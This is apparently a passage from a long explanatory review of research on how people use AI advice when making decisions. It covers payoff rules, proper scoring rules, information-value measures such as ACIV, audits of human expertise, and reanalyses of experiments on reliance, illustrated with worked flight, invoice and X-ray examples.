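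If researchers assume that people already know roughly how often flights are late, the scores partly measure how well each person's guess matches the researchers' data. Hullman and colleagues also consider this unfair, since participants can score well only if they share the researchers' assumptions. When people's own knowledge matters, Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each person's answer before the advice appears and treating it as part of the information, as Guo and colleagues do.

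### Leaving out the payoffs

In the earlier flight example, if p is the chance of a delay, the expected payoffs are

book: 0.5 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 0.5 − 1.5p

decline: −0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × p = −0.5 + 1.3p

Booking is better only when p is below 1/2.8, or about 36%. If the researchers count right and wrong decisions instead, booking is better whenever p is below 50%. Between 36% and 50%, the two rules require opposite choices. For 100 flights that each have a 40% chance of delay, booking them all gives 60 right decisions on average and a total payoff of −10. Declining them all gives 40 right decisions but a payoff of +2. Participants who are told only "do your best" could reasonably follow either rule, and researchers with the other rule in mind would count their choices as mistakes.

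The payoff rule can also determine whether a person or an algorithm appears to decide better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges with a risk score that predicts, among other things, whether defendants will fail to appear in court. On that outcome, the judges did better if a false positive, meaning a wrong prediction that someone would fail to appear, was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios, the data did not show that the judges were better.

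Many experiments pay everyone the same fee, whatever they answer. Under this *flat* rule, a rational agent who cared only about money would have no reason to prefer one answer to another. If thinking takes effort, the agent would click through as fast as possible. Most participants probably try harder than that, but they have to guess what counts as doing well. Researchers who pay a flat fee and then grade accuracy are evaluating participants by a different rule from the one they used to pay them. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend using the same rule for both. They want participants to know the rule even if no money depends on it.

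### Asking for probabilities

The one exception to the same-rule requirement is that researchers can ask people for a probability instead of a decision. They then have to pay people in a way that makes reporting the probability they actually believe the best strategy, and some natural-looking payment rules fail to do this.

Suppose a participant believes that a flight has a 70% chance of being late. The researchers pay $1 minus the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the flight is late, 0 if it isn't). An honest report of 70% earns 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 58 cents on average, while a report of 100% earns an average of 70 cents. Participants can therefore earn more by exaggerating, and researchers who assumed the reports were honest would mistake the effect of the payment rule for overconfidence.

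If they subtract the *square* of the distance instead, the honest report earns 79 cents on average and the exaggerated one still earns 70. No report earns more on average than the honest one. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*, and this one is the quadratic or Brier rule.

Researchers who know what someone believes can work out the best decision for that person under any payoff rule. A person who puts the chance of delay at 40% should decline under the flight payoffs but book if only accuracy counts. A probability also contains more information than a yes or no. But as Hullman and colleagues acknowledge, people can find scoring rules hard to interpret, and participants who don't realise that honest answers maximise their expected score may not report what they believe.

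### Four ways to lose payoff

Once participants have everything they need, researchers can ask where the participants went wrong. Hullman and colleagues divide the possible losses into four types, ordered by the steps a rational agent would take.

Suppose one flight in five is late, and the AI predicts a delay for 60% of late flights and 20% of punctual ones. When it predicts a delay, the probability that the flight will be late is

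(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

That is above 36%, so under the flight payoffs a traveller should decline. Four travellers book anyway:

| Loss | What the traveller does | Traveller's estimate of the chance of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prior loss | Thinks that only one flight in ten is late | 25% |
| Receiver loss | Misreads the AI's prediction as "on time" | 11% |
| Updating loss | Moves only halfway from 20% to 43% | 31% |
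| Optimization loss | Gets 43%, but books because the flight will probably be on time | 43% |

Each traveller gives up 0.2 in expected payoff by booking (−0.14) instead of declining (about 0.06). All four make the same choice, so researchers who recorded only the bookings couldn't tell them apart. They could identify the first traveller by asking how often flights are late, the second by asking what the AI predicted, and the fourth by asking for a probability.

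If the researchers never said how often flights are late, the first traveller's guess was as good as any other, and it makes little sense to call the result a loss. Participants can also misunderstand the instructions, which may contribute to any of the four losses. A test for one kind of loss therefore also tests whether people understood the task. Hullman and colleagues do not settle how best to estimate each loss. Their optimization loss is narrower than the one Wu and colleagues measured on charts, which also includes mistakes in forming beliefs.

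### How many experiments pass

To find out how common the problem is, Hullman and colleagues drew 46 studies at random from *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of more than 100 papers. They excluded seven whose tasks had no right answer, such as judging whether a decision seemed fair or a film recommendation was appealing. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

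Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and three of the 10 did so in only some of their experimental conditions. Another 25, nearly two-thirds of the total, did not give enough, and the remaining four described their procedure too vaguely to judge.

The results for payment were no better. Seven of the 39 studies evaluated people by the same rule they used to pay them, and 14 paid a flat fee. According to the published coding, only four studies fully met both the information standard and the same-rule standard. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues wrote two of those four. Another of the four paid a flat fee, which the reviewers count as a clear payoff rule because it gives every answer a score.

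Some studies told people the odds but got them wrong. The researchers reported the AI's accuracy on its test data, then showed participants cases on which its accuracy was different. If participants learned the right answers as they went along, their experience contradicted the instructions. Researchers also rarely calculated the best achievable score. They graded people against 100%, which even a rational agent often couldn't reach.

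The exact count depends on judgment. An earlier version of the review, which Jessica Hullman blogged about in January 2024, found that 6 of 35 studies passed. It had a sample of the same size but excluded 11 studies instead of seven. Two of the reviewers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so there is no measure of how often two people would code the same study the same way. Still, the share that passed was low in both versions, at 17% in the earlier one and 26% in the later one.

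Most of the 46 studies date from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots became common sources of advice. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a newer review, covers 97 papers published up to November 2023, all of which recruited participants online. It draws partly on the same survey, so the samples may overlap. It examines only payment, not whether participants knew the odds.

Kaur and colleagues found that 52 of the 97 papers mentioned a bonus, though some of those bonuses depended on luck or on finishing the task. Between 36 and 41 papers mentioned only a base payment, depending on which of the review's totals one uses. Only five papers discussed how they explained the payment to participants. Others may have explained it without reporting it, but readers of those papers can't tell what problem the participants thought they were solving.

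### What happens when researchers raise the stakes

Stating the payoffs would hardly matter if people ignored them. Several experiments have varied the payoffs and measured the effect on reliance.

When people must choose between two answers and both mistakes are equally bad, the best choice is the more likely answer, however high the stakes. Higher stakes do justify more effort to work out which answer that is. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. On some reviews, a right answer earned 50 cents. On others, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, which raised V, the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer, from $0.50 to $1.30.

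People put in more effort, spending 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Unaided people get only about 55% of these reviews right, so they may have found little in the extra time that could help them. Among participants who saw no explanation of the advice, the rate of keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong fell by 6%.

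It is hard to say whether that made participants' reliance worse, because Haduong and Smith also withheld the odds. As in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the AI was 86% accurate in general but right on only half of the reviews that participants saw, and they knew neither figure. Haduong and Smith also included equal numbers of genuine and fake reviews among the reviews the AI got right and among those it got wrong. Exactly half of the reviews that the AI called genuine were therefore genuine, so that verdict didn't help participants tell genuine reviews from fake ones.

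Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, gave participants better information about the odds. Before the main task of diagnosing imaginary creatures from X-rays, they practised on 20 cases with the right answers provided. The AI got 14 of these right, or 70%, and it was equally accurate in the main task, with 28 of 40 right. One group could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy was low. The other could lose £4.50 and read that the disease was life-threatening. The second group took longer to decide but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

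This is weak evidence because there were only 52 participants, and the two bonuses differed in more than size. The smaller one began to shrink when accuracy fell below 75% and reached zero at 60%, while the larger one began to shrink below 90% and reached zero at 75%. If each shrank linearly, someone who accepted all 40 of the AI's diagnoses would have kept £1 of the smaller bonus and none of the larger. Participants in the high-stakes group therefore had more reason to look for the AI's mistakes, unless they thought they couldn't score above 75%, in which case another right answer would earn them nothing. The story about the disease also suggested that some mistakes were worse than others, although the bonus counted them all equally.

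When people are allowed not to answer a question, the payoffs can change whether they should. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In some conditions, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" earned nothing, so answering raised a person's expected earnings only if they had a better than 50% chance of being right.

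The table shows the results of their third study, in which people got a reminder of the payoffs before every question. The last column can be derived from the other two.

| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With stakes, people who had the AI lost an average of 6 cents a question, and people without it lost half a cent. The stakes did help a little: people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and answered a larger share correctly. In the previous study, which explained the payoffs only at the start, the stakes had no clear effect on how often people said "I don't know". The reminders may explain the difference, but the previous study also asked people how confident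 they were, which might have encouraged them to guess.

People's reluctance to say "I don't know" could have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been because the advice was usually wrong. Whether delegation is sensible depends on how accurate people could expect the AI to be, and the procedure gave them no figure. Someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have expected to gain 6 cents by repeating its answer.

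The confidence ratings from the earlier study support this reading. With stakes, people who had access to the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, well above the break-even point, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. They were badly overconfident, since they got only 17% of the questions right, but that is an error in their beliefs rather than in their decision to answer. If the ratings are roughly honest, the clearer sign of poor decisions is in the group without the AI, who answered 79% of the questions despite an average confidence of only 37.7.

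The experiment shows that access to an AI makes people far less likely to admit ignorance. But in the conditions without stakes, a wrong answer paid the same as "I don't know", so the experiment doesn't show that people in those conditions were wrong to answer.

In the third study of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave varied both the payoffs and what people could learn about the odds. The 450 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI that sometimes gave it. One group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. The other received no bonus and no feedback. Among people who consulted the AI, the combination of bonus and feedback raised the rate at which they rejected its wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. It also raised the rate at which they accepted its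 right answers slightly, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Because participants received the bonus and the feedback together, nobody can say which one helped. The first group also did much better on a puzzle without the AI (64.2% correct, compared with 42.4%), so they may have caught more of the AI's mistakes by solving the puzzles more carefully rather than by learning how often the AI was wrong.

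Paying for performance can also make people rely on an AI more. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices. Participants paid for their own accuracy or for beating other participants spent longer on the task and relied more on the algorithm than those on fixed pay. Greiner and colleagues contrast this with two experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which rewards made people rely on their own efforts instead of a helpful algorithm.

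Averaging these results into a general effect of incentives on reliance would be a mistake, because a reward gives people a reason both to follow good advice and to reject bad advice. Its effect should therefore depend on which kind of advice they get and whether they can tell the difference. The experiments agree that people usually work harder when the stakes are higher, so results from people on flat pay may not reliably predict how people behave when they have something to lose.

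### Objections to spelling everything out

Few doctors who use an AI at work know exactly how often it is wrong, and nobody gives them a payoff table. Hullman and colleagues disagree with researchers who think that leaving these details out of an experiment makes it more realistic. They argue that participants don't bring their real goals and beliefs to an experiment. A traveller who could miss an important event will study a flight's record closely, while someone booking imaginary flights may not. Each participant fills the gaps in the instructions differently, which Hullman calls "heterogeneity by design". These differences mix with any real ones the researchers hoped to find, and there is no reason to expect guesses made in an experiment to resemble the beliefs people hold at work.

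This is a good reason not to call the participants biased, but a weaker reason to avoid such experiments. A hospital whose doctors will use an AI without knowing its accuracy may want to know how they will respond to it, and an experiment that withholds the accuracy comes closer to answering that question. Hullman and colleagues hold that researchers can still report that an AI raised or lowered participants' accuracy, as long as they don't add that the participants used it badly. Researchers can also run a first study to find out what people in a particular job value, then use the answer as the payoff rule in a second.

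Another objection is that people ignore small payments. Reading the flags in the invoice example raises accuracy by four percentage points. If a right decision earns 10 cents more than a wrong one, reading them on 20 invoices is worth 8 cents in total, so a participant who ignores the flags may be choosing sensibly. Hullman and colleagues recommend calculating this value before running the experiment. They also point out that the objection doesn't affect their main argument, which is about what researchers can conclude from people's behaviour, however much the payments change it.

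Researchers may also be unable to tell participants everything. If an AI uses dozens of details about each case, they can't list how often it is right for every combination. Hullman and colleagues suggest showing participants a sample of cases with the right answers and judging them against an agent who saw only the same sample. That standard can be quite loose. Someone who saw the AI get 14 of 20 practice cases right, as in Johnson's experiment, could only conclude that its accuracy was probably between 48% and 86%.

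Fully informing participants can even ruin an experiment, as an example from Hullman and colleagues shows. Participants see election forecasts and decide whether to vote. They win 50 cents if their candidate wins, and voting costs 25 cents. The researchers simulate each election from the forecast alone, so the participant's vote makes no difference. If participants know this, the best choice is never to vote, and the experiment measures only how many of them misunderstood. Many who don't know it will assume that their vote counts, and then nobody can say what they should have done. Clearer instructions won't fix this problem, so the researchers need to design a different experiment.

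Some researchers reject the rational agent as a standard. Hullman and colleagues don't insist on it, but they ask anyone who calls a decision bad by another standard to state that standard just as precisely.

### A specimen experiment

An experiment on the invoice problem could meet the standard with this design. Participants are not accountants, and each sees 40 invoices drawn at random from a large pool.

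| Part of the design | Specification |
|---|---|
| State | The invoice is either in order or bad. Half of the pool is bad, and participants know this. |
| Signal | The invoice, the AI's recommendation, and a flag that reads "high confidence" or "low confidence". |
| Odds | Before starting, participants see how often the AI and earlier participants were right under each flag, together and separately. |
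| Actions | Pay or hold. Participants decide once before seeing the AI's recommendation and once after. |
| Payoff rule | A right final decision earns 50 cents and a right first decision 10 cents. Wrong decisions earn nothing, and both kinds of mistake count equally. |
| Beliefs | On ten further invoices, participants see the advice and state the probability that the invoice is bad. The quadratic rule determines their pay. |
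| Understanding | Participants must pass a short quiz on the odds and payoffs, and the payoffs stay on the screen. |
| Evaluation | Researchers report average earnings from final decisions, next to the rational baseline and the rational benchmark. |

The odds would come from a pilot study with similar people. If the pilot produced the same counts as the original invoice example, participants would learn that the AI and an earlier participant disagreed on 180 of 600 high-flag invoices and 170 of 400 low-flag invoices. They would also learn that the AI was right in 135 of the high-flag disagreements and 65 of the low-flag ones. The AI would have to be equally accurate on good and bad invoices, or participants would need separate counts for "pay" and "hold".

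The researchers can then work out how much people's earnings depend on how they use the AI before recruiting anyone. Over 40 final decisions, people can expect to earn $15.00 if they always keep their first answer, $16.00 if they always follow the AI, and $16.80 if they follow it only on high flags. Reading the flags is therefore worth 80 cents more than always following the AI. If that seems too little to hold people's attention, the researchers should raise the payoffs.

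They can also check whether the experiment is large enough. An experiment comparing two ways of displaying the flag, with 200 people using each, would have a good chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about two percentage points, or 40 cents per person, but could easily miss a much smaller one.

Suppose participants follow the AI in 60% of disagreements and ignore the flag. They would earn $15.60 on average, $1.20 less than the benchmark. The researchers could fairly say that these people used the advice badly, because the instructions contained everything they needed to do better. A participant much better than the pilot group at spotting bad invoices might have good reason to override the AI more often, so the researchers should compare each person's first answers with the pilot's 75% before criticising any individual.

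## Telling missing information from poor use of it

In the specimen experiment, participants who ignored the flag earned $15.60, and perfect use of the advice would have earned them $16.80. Suppose instead that the AI is right 80% of the time whatever the flag shows. The same participants would still earn $15.60, but nobody could expect more than $16.00. They would fall $4.40 short of a perfect score, 40 cents because they used the advice badly and $4.00 because nobody had the information needed to do better.

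A researcher who looks only at the $15.60 can't tell these two experiments apart, although the remedies differ. Teaching people to read the flag would help in the original experiment but not in the other, where people need a new source of information, such as a phone call to the supplier.

### How much better reliance could gain

Researchers can calculate the value of any signal from a table of counts, as in the flag example. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices, half of them bad. An agent who sees no signal gets 500 right. On 300 invoices the supplier's bank details have changed, and 230 of those are bad. An agent who holds these 300 and pays the rest gets 230 + 430 = 660 right, so the bank details are worth 160 right decisions. The letterhead is blurred on 440 invoices, and 310 of those are bad. An agent who holds these 440 and pays the rest gets 310 + 370 = 680 right, so the letterhead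 is worth 180 right decisions.

The same calculation, applied to the choice between the person and the AI, gives the gap between the rational baseline and the rational benchmark. If the gap is close to zero, better reliance can raise a poor team only to about the level of its better member, which the team could also reach by always following that member. The questions that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini came close to this case, since routing them by the AI's confidence barely raised accuracy. But a small gap shows only that the signals in the calculation add little. A signal that identified the questions on which people were right and the AI wrong would still have been valuable.

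### What a signal adds to decisions already made

The letterhead is worth more than the bank details to someone who knows nothing else, but the clerk has already looked at the invoice. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo and colleagues therefore measure what a signal adds to the decisions people have already made. They call this the *agent-complementary information value*, or ACIV:

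ACIV(x; D) = R(D, x) − R(D)

D stands for the recorded decisions and x for the extra signal. R(D) is the expected payoff of a rational agent who sees only the decisions and knows how often each one occurs with each state. R(D, x) is the agent's expected payoff when it also sees the signal. The agent treats the decisions as evidence and doesn't have to follow them, so a clerk who was wrong about 90% of invoices would be as useful to it as one who was right about 90%.

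Suppose the clerk gets 750 of the 1,000 invoices right, with these results:

| Clerk's decision | Bank details | Bad invoices | Good invoices | Agent's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Changed | 150 | 50 | Hold |
| Hold | Unchanged | 225 | 75 | Hold |
| Pay | Changed | 80 | 20 | Hold |
| Pay | Unchanged | 45 | 355 | Pay |

With only the clerk's decisions, the agent can do no better than copy them, so R(D) is 0.75. With the bank details as well, the agent also holds the 100 invoices in the third row and gets 810 right, so the ACIV is 0.06.

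Now suppose that 75% of the invoices the clerk holds are bad, and 25% of the invoices the clerk pays are bad, whether or not the letterhead is blurred. The letterhead then never changes the agent's action, so its ACIV is zero. The clerk probably already uses it, since it was worth 180 right decisions alone. A signal that was worthless alone could also have an ACIV of zero, so it helps to calculate a signal's value alone as well as its ACIV.

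The clerk made 250 mistakes. Better use of the bank details would have reduced that number by 60. Avoiding the remaining 190 would require information that is in neither the bank details nor the clerk's decisions.

Guo and colleagues also define a version for single cases, which averages the gain over the cases where the signal has a particular reading. On the 300 invoices with changed bank details, the agent gets 230 right with the signal and 170 without it, a gain of 0.2 per invoice. On the other 700, the gain is zero. A manager could use these figures to decide when to show the clerk a warning.

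### People with the information in front of them

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the recorded information, and the judgments people made alone contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%. Missing information can't explain the gap between 30% and 65%, because people could see the predictions.

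The measure also suggests what people overlooked. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, compared seven features of the videos. Of the seven, knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's judgments the most and the AI's predictions the least. Evidently the AI had already picked up the flicker and people had not. Seeing the AI's prediction gave people only part of the information they had missed.

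It is harder to show that an AI with a higher ACIV helps people more. Guo and colleagues examined four tasks in which 1,088 people revised their answers after seeing an AI's advice, and concluded that ACIV predicted the improvement. Judging art, the task with the highest ACIV, did show the largest improvement. But ACIV was higher for census questions than for questions about cities (0.115 against 0.092, in squared error), and people's errors fell by less on the census questions (0.014 against 0.034).

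They then ran their own experiment, in which 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers relabeled two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features, with some noise added. The other used only the four that people could read. Both were wrong by about 14% on average, but the first could add more to people's own estimates, with an ACIV of 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the second.

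Some participants also saw a SHAP explanation, which shows how far each feature moved the AI's prediction. Others saw SHAP with highlights on the features that contributed most to what the prediction added to human estimates. The table shows how much the AI reduced people's average error, in percentage points.

| AI model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ACIV | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
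| Lower ACIV | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

The paper concludes that the AI with more complementary information helped people more. But across all the explanations, the results were 6.24 against 5.96, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555), and without highlights that AI helped slightly less than the other. The evidence for the highlights is better. With the higher-ACIV model, they helped more than both plain SHAP (p = 0.002) and no explanation (p = 0.010). These tests count each of a participant's 12 estimates as a separate observation, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

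Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, found a larger effect by training a language model to point out relevant details that an existing recommendation had missed. They asked 232 people to predict whether a majority of all annotators had judged conversations with a chatbot to be toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and the majority verdict of annotators from one demographic group. With no further help, people were right 49.8% of the time. With predictions from a strong model, the most informative help offered, they were right 48.2% of the time. The details chosen by the trained model raised accuracy to 60.9%.

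Those details came from conversations that people could already read, so a rational agent who knew how every detail related to the verdict would have gained nothing from being shown them again. People therefore had the information but didn't use it well, perhaps because they didn't know which details mattered. Poor use can itself be a lack of knowledge about how the details change the odds of each verdict, and a sentence of instruction may then help more than another signal.

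### Whether experts know something the algorithm doesn't

A hospital considering automating a decision faces the reverse problem of finding out whether its doctors have information that the algorithm lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's won't settle this, because a doctor who learns something extra by talking to the patient can still be less accurate if they read the test results badly.

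*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test of the hypothesis that, among patients with the same recorded features, the doctor's decision is unrelated to the outcome. The researchers find pairs of patients whose features are identical or nearly so. They toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and then count the errors in the whole set. They repeat the tosses and the count many times. If the doctors know nothing beyond the recorded features, their real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled sets, the doctors must be using other information.

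The test was tried on 3,617 emergency patients with internal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, including 99% of those who turned out to need it, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission and been right 60% of the time. By these figures, the hospital would do about as well using the score alone.

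But the doctors did know something that the score doesn't capture. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two needed admission. They admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance (p < 0.001). One possible reason is that doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

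The result holds however serious one kind of mistake is relative to the other, so it doesn't show how much the doctors' knowledge is worth. The test also assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes. That is a fair approximation here, because other specialists decided on treatment after admission. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to the actions of college advisers, where the assumption is less safe. An adviser's help is supposed to change how a student does, so a link between help and outcomes could mean that the help worked rather than that the adviser chose the right student.

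### Patients who look the same to every algorithm

Matching identical cases fails for X-rays, since no two are the same. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead groups cases so that, within each group, no algorithm in a given class makes predictions that vary appreciably with the outcome. If an expert's predictions do vary with the outcome within a group, the expert is adding something, which may be information that the algorithms never received or a pattern in the same data that they failed to learn.

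One paper compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. All eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for the same 148 patients (29.6%). Three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the healthy patients in this group, while the algorithms cleared none. The paper concludes that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these patients, as measured by the correlation between diagnosis and truth.

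The comparison looks different when measured by the number of correct diagnoses. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right about 106. The radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. They correctly identified some healthy patients but missed nearly as many sick ones, or more.

### The same knowledge under another payoff rule

When the first of those radiologists gave a negative diagnosis, 18 of the 35 patients were healthy. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling the algorithms in these cases gains one correct diagnosis on balance. If a missed collapse is even slightly worse than a false alarm, the 17 misses outweigh the 18 avoided false alarms, and the hospital should ignore the radiologist. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, following the radiologist prevents harm equivalent to 37 misses, although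 the radiologist knows the same amount in every case.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the average payoff lost by sticking to the AI's choice after hearing the person's opinion. This value is zero unless at least one opinion the person might give would change the best action.

They tested how much this matters with five radiologists and five chest conditions, or 25 pairings of reader and condition. For each pairing, they measured how much the reader's opinion improved the AI's probabilities and how much it improved decisions. When both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the average correlation between the two improvements was 0.48. When detecting the disease was worth five times as much as correctly ruling it out, the average correlation was −0.05. With the values reversed, it was −0.11, but that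 average included only seven pairings, because in the other 18 the reader's opinion never changed the best decision. The evidence that the correlation disappears is therefore stronger than the evidence that it becomes negative.

The difference matters when experts are scarce. When payoffs were equal and there was time to review only 10% of the X-rays, choosing those where the reader was most likely to improve the decision gained 0.088 per X-ray. Choosing those where the reader was expected to add the most information gained 0.046, less than the 0.074 gained by choosing the X-rays closest to the AI's decision threshold.

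ACIV takes the payoff rule as an input, so it can allow for all this. But Guo and colleagues scored the deepfake judgments with the quadratic rule, which rewards any improvement in a probability, even one that would not change a decision. When the payoffs are uncertain, they suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold at which a person might switch from one action to the other. A signal with the highest value at every threshold is at least as good as the others for any decision about that state. They compared five AI models that look for heart problems in chest X-rays, and one added the most value to radiologists' reports at every threshold. If no signal is best at every threshold, someone has to choose the payoffs.

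### Estimates from limited data

The invoice table has only four rows, but for X-rays researchers need a prediction model, and the estimated value of the information depends on which model they choose. On the heart data, Guo and colleagues estimated the value of the available information at 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with a method that combines decision trees. They prove that when payoffs run from 0 to 1, such an estimate can be too low by at most twice the model's average calibration error. Here the estimates could be too low by as much as 0.05 to 0.08, which is large relative to the estimates themselves.

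Errors in a method's probabilities can also make it find value in a person's opinion when there is none. Shah and colleagues simulated problems in which the person's opinion never changed the best action. Their method correctly found no value when its probabilities were accurate. When they distorted the probabilities it assigned after taking the person's opinion into account, by about as much as turning 50% into 73%, it found value in 23% to 40% of cases.

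Testing signals one at a time can also miss the value they have in combination. A supplier's country and its bank's country may each not help predict whether an invoice is bad, yet a mismatch between the two could indicate a forgery. Guo and colleagues address this by averaging the value a signal adds across every combination of the other signals, but their method covers only recorded signals.

### Knowledge that leaves no trace

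ACIV assumes that any information people use will show up as variation in their decisions. But a choice between two actions can hide much of that information. An emergency doctor may think one patient far more likely to need treatment than another and still admit both. Since the doctors in the bleeding study admitted 86% of patients, their decisions probably reveal only part of what they knew. Asking for a probability instead of a decision would recover more of what they knew.

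Researchers can also lose information when they process data. To compare the heart models with radiologists, Guo and colleagues used software to reduce each written report to a set of findings marked positive, negative or uncertain. Some of the information the AI seemed to add may have been in the original reports.

Information is hardest to detect when a person has it but doesn't use it. Suppose a supplier phones the clerk to warn of forged invoices, and the clerk pays one anyway because the AI recommends it. The record looks the same as if the clerk had never got the call. The test for expertise would find nothing, and a manager might conclude that the clerk had nothing to add. One remedy may be to ask for the information directly. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a paper on film recommendations, cites a 2021 finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that when people know something an algorithm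 doesn't, asking them for that information can work better than asking for a complete forecast. If the manager asks whether the supplier has been in touch, the record will include the call even if the clerk ignores the warning.

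## Which mistakes people make with the AI's advice

People can have all the information they need and still use it badly, as the viewers of deepfake videos did. They may follow the AI too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. Some treat the AI's answer as new evidence when it partly repeats what they already know, and trusting the AI more could make that mistake worse.

### Three older experiments, reanalysed

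Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments from 2019 and 2021 using their distinction between reliance loss and discrimination loss. The experiments' AI systems are long out of date, but the new analysis changes what the results imply about people.

In the oldest experiment, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants did better when they saw more information from the AI, and best when they saw both its answer and its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that in every condition, participants would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers. They followed the AI so rarely that even an agent who followed it equally often, but in the best cases, would have scored lower than the AI alone. However, a rational agent who saw both people's answers and the AI's scored only slightly higher than the AI, so Guo and colleagues consider the experiment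 poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. On LSAT questions, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve their scores further overall. The explanations raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, so in the original paper the researchers suspected over-reliance.

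Guo and colleagues agree that these people followed the AI more often than a rational agent would. But they lost very little by doing so, and almost all of their shortfall was discrimination loss. Hindsight inflates the estimate of that loss, but if the conclusion is right, telling them to trust the AI less would have recovered almost nothing. They needed a way to recognise the questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

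Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested the popular remedy of making people decide before they see the advice. Participants judged whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment with the question, while others gave their own first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The original paper found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who decided first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Deciding first apparently brought them closer to the right amount of reliance but didn't help them choose when to rely on the AI.

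This result is the least certain of the three because people who saw the AI's assessment from the start never recorded an answer of their own.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

A discrimination loss shows that people followed the AI in the wrong cases, but not why. Agarwal and Moehring, who also ran the fact-checking experiment, looked for the reason with colleagues in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and measured how far the radiologists changed their minds.

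The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental setup, they also saw the AI's probabilities that various medical conditions were present, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. For each medical condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

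Most radiologists saw each patient once. To find out how the AI changed a particular radiologist's mind about a particular patient, the researchers had 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each condition and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists. The main conclusions held when the researchers set the standard in several other ways.

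The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could make use of extra information.

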